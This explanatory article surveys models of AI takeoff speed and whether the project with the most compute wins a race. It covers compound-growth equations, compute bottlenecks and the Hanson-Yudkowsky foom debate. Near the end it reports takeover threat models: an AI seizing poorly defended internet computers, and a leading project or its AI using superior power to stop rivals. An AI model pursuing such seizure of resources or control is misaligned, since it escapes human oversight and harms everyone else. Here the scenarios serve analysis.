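# Compounding returns to computing power: models of AI takeoff and of who gets there first

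## Computing power, compound growth and takeoff: the background

AI developers increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better AI then helps to make still better AI, much as interest on savings earns further interest. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and concluded that a machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this conclusion does not follow automatically, because further improvements may become harder to find, or an input that AI cannot supply may run short.

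Most models in this field treat computing power as a central input, since AI systems need chips both for training and for running. If AI helps to build AI and chips set the pace, will the project with the most chips reach the goal first, and how soon? The goal is usually AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Authors call it transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary.

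### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer's chips can perform. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, and analysts often express a stock of chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are too uncertain (Google DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million) to establish which developer used the most.

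A developer uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the long calculation that produces a finished model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often on a smaller scale. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as AI researchers inside the company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) stresses that all three uses draw on the same chips. A developer that serves more customers therefore has less compute left for research.

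Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, so final training probably accounts for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor who can learn that from the leader needs far fewer chips than the leader did.

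The split also matters for reading the models, because "compute" means different things in different equations, and a model can rule out one kind of shortage without ruling out another. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it means the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and the model has no term for a shortage of chips for experiments or training. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the possible bottleneck is compute for experiments.

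### Software progress and effective compute

Besides better chips, AI benefits from software progress, which is improvement in algorithms and data that gets the same performance from less compute, or more from the same compute. An Epoch AI newsletter post gives the example of the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The best guess in the post is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible.

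Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives an example in which one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, a developer with 2025 software and four times as many chips as it had in 2020 has 4 × 10 = 40 times as much effective compute. A rival with half as many chips has the same effective compute if its software is twice as efficient, so comparing chip counts is enough to identify the leader only if everyone's software is about equally efficient.

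Using a single multiplier is a risky simplification because it assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When an advantage grows with scale like this, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from buying more chips, and would stop if developers stopped adding them. The definition also fits poorly when a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but does not make a higher level possible.

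Efficiency matters in running models as well as in training them, and gains in running them can feed back into research. Suppose a developer has enough inference compute to run 1,000 AI researchers. If new methods halve the compute each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000, all of which can look for the next improvement. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind with a fixed stock of chips. Whether it can happen is the main dispute in the recent literature.

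### Growth that compounds

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is then constant and can be converted into a yearly rate. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year and eightfold in eighteen months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, which implies a doubling time of just under six months. When two quantities are multiplied together, their doublings add up. If chips double twice a year and software efficiency doubles once, effective compute doubles three times a year, or once every four months.

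Linear growth adds a constant amount each year, instead of the constant proportion that exponential growth adds. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The table gives how many years each kind takes to reach a given multiple of its starting level, if all three first double in one year.

| Multiple of the start | Linear (adds the starting amount every year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Faster than exponential (each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before) |
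|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 4.5 |

The exponential and accelerating columns are hard to tell apart early on, because they differ by about ten weeks at the second doubling, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI progress. Later they diverge widely. The doubling times in the last column add up to five years, so under this rule the quantity becomes infinite at that date. No real quantity does this, so the rule must fail before then. The model doesn't determine how much growth takes place first.

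Which pattern applies depends on how strongly the level already reached speeds up further progress. In a simple model, the speed of growth is proportional to that level raised to a power, called the feedback exponent. An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary compound interest. Below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. Above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and an exponent of about 1.3 produces the last column of the table. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI alone is enough to make progress speed up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case where ability becomes infinite in finite time. They add that acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later, since the strength of the feedback can itself change.

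Economists know the accelerating case from theories of long-run growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains how it arises. Output depends on ideas as well as on workers and machines, and everybody can use the same idea at once. If society can also build workers, in the form of AI, then reinvesting output increases every input, and doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Under those increasing returns, growth is faster than exponential. The paper defines "explosive growth" differently, as world output in a year more than 30% above its previous peak. Steady growth of 35% a year would therefore count as explosive, even though it is only exponential.

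Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this. Cunningham and colleagues report from earlier research that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the exponent is well below 1 when the number of researchers stays constant, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could supply that effort. Whether it would supply enough depends on the returns to software research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

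### Takeoff, and durations that do not compare

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a partial level of ability to a much higher one, and authors define those two levels very differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), sets out two older definitions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months to years and slow if decades or more. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The two definitions can give different results for the same events. If AI reaches superintelligence inside a laboratory before anyone deploys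 it, takeoff by Bostrom's definition may be over before world output grows any faster.

Davidson starts takeoff earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends it at AI that could automate all of them. Tasks count only if there are enough chips to run the copies that would replace the workers. He calls the 20% fairly arbitrary, but notes that a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and that at 50% the world might already be changing beyond recognition. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has milestones for an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and for superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's later work, which Gan takes as his starting point, the period ends when AI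 dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and lasts an estimated 1.5 years at full speed. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) sets the upper end higher, at a system more capable than large organisations of people.

Davidson's median of about three years and the AI Futures Project's 1.5 are measured between different milestones, so they don't show that the second group expects progress at twice the speed. Davidson starts from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work. An Automated Coder might be able to do much more than that, or less, because its definition doesn't set a share. The choice of endpoints matters a lot even within Davidson's own report. His three years cover the move from 20% to 100% of tasks, and he guesses that the further step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than one.

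The length of a takeoff doesn't determine its date either, since a takeoff that starts late can still be fast. But length matters a good deal in a race. A developer with a six-month lead can finish a five-month takeoff before its nearest rival starts one, while the same lead is a small part of a takeoff that lasts ten years.

### How far one input can replace another

AI may supply research labour in enormous quantities while chips for experiments stay scarce. What happens then depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. In terms of prices, if labour becomes 1% dearer relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula from economics. With equal weights on compute K and research labour L, research output F is

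F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

and at σ = 1, where the exponents break down, it becomes the square root of K × L.

For example, a developer might start with compute K = 1 and research labour L = 1, so F = 1. Automation then raises L to 100 while K stays at 1.

- At σ = 0.5 the inner exponent is −1, and F = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 2.
- At σ = 1, F = √100 = 10.
- At σ = 2 the inner exponent is ½, and F = (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

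If labour rose another hundredfold, to 10,000, output would reach about 2,550 at σ = 2 and 100 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5 it would stay at 2, because for any σ below 1 the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. A compute bottleneck is this ceiling when compute is the scarce input. Its height depends on the weights, and would be 5 if compute had a weight of one fifth instead of one half. A low σ therefore allows a one-off gain, possibly a large one, but output cannot keep growing through added labour alone.

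The same formula bears on who wins. Give a second developer 100 units of research labour too, but twice the compute for experiments. At σ = 0.5 its research output is almost double the first developer's; at σ = 2 it is only about 8% higher. The more stubbornly research depends on experiments, the more a larger stock of chips is worth. (The example understates the advantage of a developer with more chips of every kind, since it could also run more AI researchers.)

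### What the models take as given

The simplest model has two teams, assumes a value for the feedback exponent and calculates how a head start changes over time. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and models progress towards it through growth in spending, chips and software. The models from Forethought, a research organisation, start with fully automated AI research and a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu also assume full automation, and estimate σ from company data. Tadepalli does not assume full automation but keeps chips and human researchers constant, while Cunningham and colleagues start with fixed training compute and then allow economic growth to pay for more. The AI Futures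 Project uses projections of a leading company's chips to forecast dates, and RAND researchers model a leader and a follower together.

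## AI research as compound interest: the simplest model with two teams

Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (about 2014) describes the feedback loop with two equations, where I is the intelligence of AI systems and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. While people do the engineering, their ability stays about the same, so dI/dt = c, where c is a constant, and I grows linearly. Once AI systems design their own successors, the designers improve along with the designs. The rate is then proportional to I itself (dI/dt = kI), so I grows exponentially.

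Tomasik doubts that this change would be as dramatic as it looks, partly because the constants matter. Suppose AI starts at one unit and human engineers add one unit a year, while AI left to improve itself would gain 10% a year. The engineers would stay ahead for almost 39 years.

### Effort, resistance and returns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom models the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement.

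*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting fast growth after AI reaches human level. Recalcitrance could be low because a project can buy more hardware, because an AI can quickly read what people have already written, or because one insight might complete a system that is otherwise ready. Optimization power should rise as human-level AI attracts money and researchers, and again as the AI takes over more of the work. His "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

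Before crossover, the feedback can be very weak. The reading-group post gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

The result also depends on how recalcitrance changes. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes effort as αI + β, where αI comes from the system and β from outside researchers. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence. Benthall thinks a linear rise is quite plausible, since a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder.

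Bostrom gives a numerical example, reported in Thorstad's philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, instead falls as the system's intelligence I grows. Recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A short calculation closely reproduces these figures if outside researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system contributes as much as they do at the start.

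In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examines the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra mental work a system gains by putting its work into larger, faster or better-designed minds. He starts with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, in which each neutron led to 1.0006 further neutrons on average and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of neutrons emerge with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return.

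For AI he describes three cases:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", computing power brings only logarithmic gains. An AI that invests w units of work gets log(w) back, and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above break-even, as in the world economy. AI does a growing share of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up gradually.
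- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains quickly. It can rewrite its software, or buy or steal access to more hardware, without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory.

### One equation and three regimes

A single equation can express most of these ideas:

dA/dt = k·C^a·A^φ.

A is the level of a team's AI, and C is its compute, which is constant for now. The exponent a determines how much extra chips speed up research. At a = 0.5, for example, four times the chips double the speed. The feedback exponent φ determines how much a higher level of AI speeds up research, and k stands for everything else. If effort grows as A^p and recalcitrance as A^q, then φ = p − q, so the early versions have the following values of φ.

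| Assumption | φ | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineers of constant ability (Tomasik) | 0 | Linear |
| Effort proportional to A, constant recalcitrance (Tomasik, Benthall) | 1 | Exponential |
| Effort and recalcitrance both proportional to A (Benthall) | 0 | Linear |
| Effort proportional to A, recalcitrance to 1/A (Bostrom's example, once the system does most of the work) | 2 | Infinite in finite time |

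With g = k·C^a and A starting at 1, the equation gives the time needed to reach a level M as the integral of 1/(g·A^φ) from A = 1 to A = M.

- For φ below 1, A = [1 + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ)), and the time to M is (M^(1−φ) − 1) / ((1−φ)g). At φ = 0.5, for example, A grows roughly as the square of time.
- For φ equal to 1, A = e^(gt), and the time to M is ln(M)/g.
- For φ above 1, A = [1 − (φ−1)gt]^(−1/(φ−1)). A becomes infinite at t = 1/((φ−1)g).

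None of these is Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which improvement soon stops. To get a fizzle, one has to add a ceiling.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives an equation of this form from the economics of research. In the standard model, progress is proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β), where L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and A measures its efficiency, then L = C × A. Progress is then proportional to C^λ·A^(1+λ−β), so a = λ and φ = 1 + λ − β.

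Growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ exceeds β. The derivation also links the two exponents, so if a is 0.5, φ cannot exceed 1.5, and it reaches that limit only if ideas don't get harder to find.

### Where the bank account fits

When φ = 1, the comparison with a savings account is exact. The interest rate is g, and at 69% a year, compounded continuously, the balance doubles every year. The work of outside researchers would be like regular deposits.

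Unlike the interest rate on a savings account, the growth rate in AI research isn't set in advance. It changes with the stock of chips and, unless φ is exactly 1, with the balance. The return isn't guaranteed either, since a laboratory can use a year's compute on ideas that fail. Unlike savers, laboratories can also copy each other's gains. A rival can use a published method, hire someone who knows it, or train on the output of the leader's models.

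Forethought's paper adds that research compounds in steps, because each trip round the loop takes time, which the paper calls the generation time. A new way of organising an AI's tools might take seconds to design, better training might take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, A cannot become infinite in finite time, however strong the feedback is.

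Waiting between updates slows growth considerably. At φ = 1.5 and g = 0.69, A reaches infinity after 2.9 years in the continuous equation. If the team can apply its gains only once a year, A is about 7 after three years and passes 100 at the sixth update. Growth still accelerates, but a team that trains new models in half the time has an advantage that doesn't appear in a count of chips.

### A race between unequal teams

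Suppose two teams are racing to build AI at 100 times the starting level. The numbers here are made up for illustration. The smaller team has g = 0.69, so at φ = 1 it doubles its level every year. Its rival has twice as many chips, which, with a = 0.5, makes the rival √2 (about 1.41) times as fast at any given level.

| φ | Smaller team reaches 100 | Team with twice the chips reaches 100 | Head start with which the smaller team ties |
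|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.0 years | 18.4 years | 13 times the rival's level |
| 1 | 6.6 years | 4.7 years | 3.9 times |
| 1.5 | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 times |

Doubling the chips saves 29% of the time in every row. Compute enters each solution only through g, and the time to any target is inversely proportional to g. Doubling the chips therefore divides the time by 2^a for any target and any φ. Stronger feedback shortens the race for both teams but doesn't change the fraction of the time that extra chips save.

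The proportion of time saved depends on a. Tomasik suspects that AI research could go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times the funding. If chips worked like funding, a speed-up of exactly ten times would put a between about 0.6 and 1, and doubling the number of chips would save between a third and a half of the time. This is one person's guess, but it shows how much the value of a larger stock of chips depends on a, which the early arguments did not specify.

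The last column shows how good the smaller team's AI must be at the start for both teams to finish together. Measured in time, the smaller team must again have already completed 29% of its own journey. The capability lead this requires depends on the strength of the feedback. With weak feedback, growth is fastest in percentage terms at the beginning, so the required 7.6 years of progress amount to a 13-fold lead. At φ = 1.5, growth begins slowly, so the required nine months amount to a lead of only 1.8 times. A team whose AI is twice as good would therefore beat a team with twice the chips at φ = 1.5, but would lose easily at φ = 0.5.

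φ also determines how large the gap in arrival times can get as the target rises. At φ = 1 or below, the gap grows without limit. At φ = 1.5, it never exceeds about ten months, because the smaller team reaches any target within 2.9 years.

### Why compounding alone does not lengthen a lead

Suppose both teams have the same chips and follow the same equation, but one starts ahead. Its lead, measured in months, doesn't grow, even though compound interest seems to suggest that it should.

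The time a team needs to climb from level x to level y is the integral of 1/(g·A^φ) from x to y, which is the same for both teams and doesn't depend on when they start. So if the follower reaches the leader's present level six months from now, it will reach every later level six months after the leader does. The same argument works for any rule in which a team's speed depends only on its own level.

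The capability ratio can still change. A team's percentage growth rate is g·A^(φ−1). When φ is above 1, the team with the higher A grows at a higher percentage rate, so the ratio grows. When φ is 1, the rates are equal and the ratio stays constant. When φ is below 1, the ratio shrinks. The table uses a six-month lead and again uses g = 0.69.

| φ | Leader's AI relative to the follower's, when the follower is at 1 | The same ratio when the leader reaches 100 |
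|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 7.5 |

Forethought's paper warns that AI which improves AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. The gap can widen even if the lead in months stays constant. Suppose each team's AI capability doubles every year until it reaches a certain level, after which AI takes over the research and progress is ten times as fast. Before the change, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.41 times as capable as the follower's. While the follower covers its last six months at the old speed, the leader goes through five doublings, so its AI ends up 32 times as capable. If progress later reaches a ceiling, the ratio falls back towards 1 as the follower catches up.

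The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Forethought's paper gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating of playing strength. Elo is essentially the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Changing the scale changes φ and the capability ratio, but not the number of months between two teams reaching the same level.

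In a real race, several things keep the lead from staying constant. If one team has more chips, as in the first example, it gains time at every level. Spillovers help the follower, because its speed then depends on the leader's level as well as its own. Tomasik compares this with business, where a company catching up knows what to aim for and can reverse-engineer the market leader's designs. If a rival can copy anything the leader had a year ago, the lead can never exceed a year.

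Competition for scarce chips can have the opposite effect. A leader whose better AI earns more money may outbid the follower for the next batch of chips, and the follower then advances through the same levels more slowly than the leader did. Separate equations for the two teams cannot represent this, so RAND researchers model the teams together.

Inputs that grow over time shorten a lead even if both teams always have equal amounts. The follower reaches each level of capability later than the leader did, so it has more chips than the leader had at that level. Suppose that both teams' compute doubles every year and a = 0.5. A lead of six months then shrinks to about seven weeks over four years, for any φ. At φ = 1, both teams' capabilities grow by the same percentage on any given date, so the ratio between them stays constant even as the lead in time shrinks by almost three quarters.

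### Does progress rise with ability?

The model assumes that AI progress speeds up in proportion to the AI's ability, or at least as a fixed power of it. Tomasik sees no reason to assume this, because the problems may get harder as progress continues. He also points out that people, who are far more intelligent than today's AI, already improve it, and that improving something less intelligent than oneself is usually easier than improving an equal.

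Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, gives examples of learning that did not lead to runaway growth. Students learn how to learn, yet further schooling eventually adds less to their productivity. Average IQ scores rose steadily over a century without accelerating. Computers made engineers much more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up, because the design tasks got harder.

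Yudkowsky partly answers this by arguing that people made all their past compounding gains, from farming to science to computers, without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve the machinery that does its thinking. He adds that evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from one early human species to the next, though he calls his version of this argument greatly oversimplified. His answer weakens the comparison with students and engineers, but it doesn't show that the problems of AI design get harder slowly enough.

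Thorstad argues that diminishing returns are a feature of the research problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI will probably not remove them. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and only enormous increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad says this also undermines Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which Bostrom inferred by assuming that roughly constant effort produced a doubling every 18 months.

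The semiconductor figures are strong evidence against constant effort, but they don't rule out compounding. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, while the effort needed rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the research labour available, labour would have grown much faster than the problems got harder. In the equation, β can be well above 0 but still smaller than λ. Forethought's models with a fixed stock of chips depend on this comparison for AI software, and its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

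Thorstad also doubts that growth in hardware is a good measure of growth in intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains. If each doubling of compute adds a fixed amount of ability instead of doubling ability, the feedback is much weaker.

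The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem because they use Elo, and a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that consistently rises exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task that AI systems can complete. Forethought describes it as having grown exponentially or faster, but also warns in its paper that it could go to infinity while the AI still lacked important abilities. The model requires a measure of useful research done per unit of compute, which neither Elo nor a time horizon provides.

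Human projects show diminishing returns as they add workers. Tomasik expects some of this to remain when many AI researchers run in parallel, even if they divide up work and communicate better than people do. Some tasks also have to happen in sequence. Both limits make λ smaller in the equation, which lowers a and φ together. This slows a takeoff and reduces the benefit of having more chips than a rival.

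Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the equation because they change its form. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. If AI research has a slow tenth of this kind, perhaps waiting for experiments, more AI labour eventually stops helping. Only A^(1−β) then remains of the feedback, so the exponent falls below 1 however large it was before. The equation leaves this out because it multiplies a power of compute by a power of ability, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more ability can always make up for a shortage of chips.

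Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so these slow steps could speed up too. That would keep the feedback going as long as such savings continue. This reply is weaker against Thorstad's hardware examples, which require mining materials, building factories and supplying large amounts of energy.

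Benthall reaches a similar conclusion about inputs by analyzing prediction. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. Accuracy has a limit, speed depends on hardware, and he argues that a system cannot sensibly improve its starting assumptions without learning from the world. He concludes that faster hardware and better data matter most, and both come from outside the system. The argument is too strict for today's laboratories, which test new designs on data and keep the ones that work. But it suggests that access to chips and data could decide a race even if every team had equally clever AI.

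Recent trends cannot settle the dispute. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad cites this case to argue that a period of fast growth is little evidence of whether the growth will last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for proportional returns by citing Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot support a claim about many rounds of self-improvement. Forethought's paper, which takes the possibility of an explosion much more seriously, also concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm one nor rule it out.

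Tomasik thinks the difference in speed between electronic and biological minds is a better argument for an explosion than the differential equations are. If an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, even research that seems slow to the AI will take very little calendar time. Tomasik reports Hanson's objection that faster minds would cause a single jump in output, not necessarily a higher growth rate afterwards. Tomasik adds that any wealthy and technically able group not too far behind could speed up its research in the same way. To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would have to turn a temporary lead into an advantage its rivals could not copy.

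## The 2008 debate on whether one project could outgrow the world

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once AI could improve AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Both men expected machine intelligence to make the world economy grow far faster than it does now, but they disagreed about who would reinvest the gains. One project could compound alone if its improvements stayed inside the system that produced them, but if each improvement soon reached other developers, suppliers and customers, the whole economy would compound together and no single project would outgrow it.

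### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson begins with tools that help improve other tools. Tool A may help engineers improve tool B, which helps them improve C, which helps them improve A. When the loop is short and each tool helps a lot with the next, the whole set improves quickly for a while. The gains usually run out. Hanson counts at most three such episodes in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

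He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a firm called UberTool, which has found a promising set of such tools and wants to spend millions improving them over many rounds. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own developers. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of this would justify an investment, so Hanson asks what evidence could establish that such a chance exists.

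Hanson's closest real example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, whose help a firm loses if it hides its tools.

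Hanson also lists what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor in a field and the others. Gaps widen if competitors start with very unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow if firms need inputs from one another, because suppliers share the winner's gains, and if leaked information and common standards make copying easier. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between competitors. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and expects the same of future innovations.

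### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added several others. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor speeds up only part of an engineer's job. An AI that improves its own reasoning can use the improvement in everything it does next, including the search for further improvements, without first finding a buyer. Yudkowsky thought factors like this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

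Yudkowsky also expected improvements to be hard to pass from one AI to another. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that checks the debaters' predictions against later events, quotes his reasons. The AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that a change to one program's code would be of little use in another. Even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts from experience, so they would in effect think in different languages. Using an improvement would then be much easier than selling it, and the compounding gains from it would stay with the AI that made it. By 2011 he was less confident of this, because chess programs had benefited from one another's techniques, but he kept his overall position.

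Yudkowsky thought such a project would need few outside supplies. He guessed that about ten insights might take AI from below human level to above it, and that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human intelligence. An AI that needed more hardware might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. He thought this kind of growth could take weeks or hours. If he was right about all this, the number of chips each developer owns would not reliably predict who wins, since a small team with the right ideas could overtake everyone.

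### From a small lead to a decisive one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to take complete control of the world. The argument that it would needs five premises:

1. One project is ahead of its nearest rival, if only by months.
2. Its AI becomes able to do most of the work of improving itself, and progress speeds up sharply.
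3. The leader gets through this fast period before any rival enters it or copies the leader's AI.
4. Far more capable AI brings other kinds of power, such as money, weapons or control of computer networks.
5. The project, or the AI itself, uses that power to stop rivals before they catch up.

In the equations for two teams, a short lead becomes a large gap in capability. But the follower still reaches every level the same number of months later, so the leader's advantage would be temporary unless the leader acted before the follower caught up. Tomasik points out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. He adds that AI would allow much more surveillance and control than was possible in the 1940s, so a monopoly on superintelligence might last even without drastic measures.

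Whether one project goes through a takeoff alone depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom thinks that two projects are unlikely to go through one at the same time if it takes days or weeks, but that several probably would if it took decades.

### Outpacing the economy, or trading with it

Tomasik considers an objection by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall one of the more convincing arguments against a local takeoff. Hall argues that a lone AI would have to outpace the entire world economy, with its billions of people, its machines and its natural resources, to become a world superpower. It would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed. Tomasik notes that power-hungry people usually do the same, going to Wall Street or Silicon Valley instead of plotting world domination on their own.

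A project with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity must double about ten more times than the rest of the world to catch up. If the project doubles every year and everyone else doubles every 25 years, this takes a little over ten years, which is a long time to keep improvements secret. If the project doubles every month, it takes about ten months. Hall's objection is much stronger against slow compounding than against the faster growth Yudkowsky had in mind.

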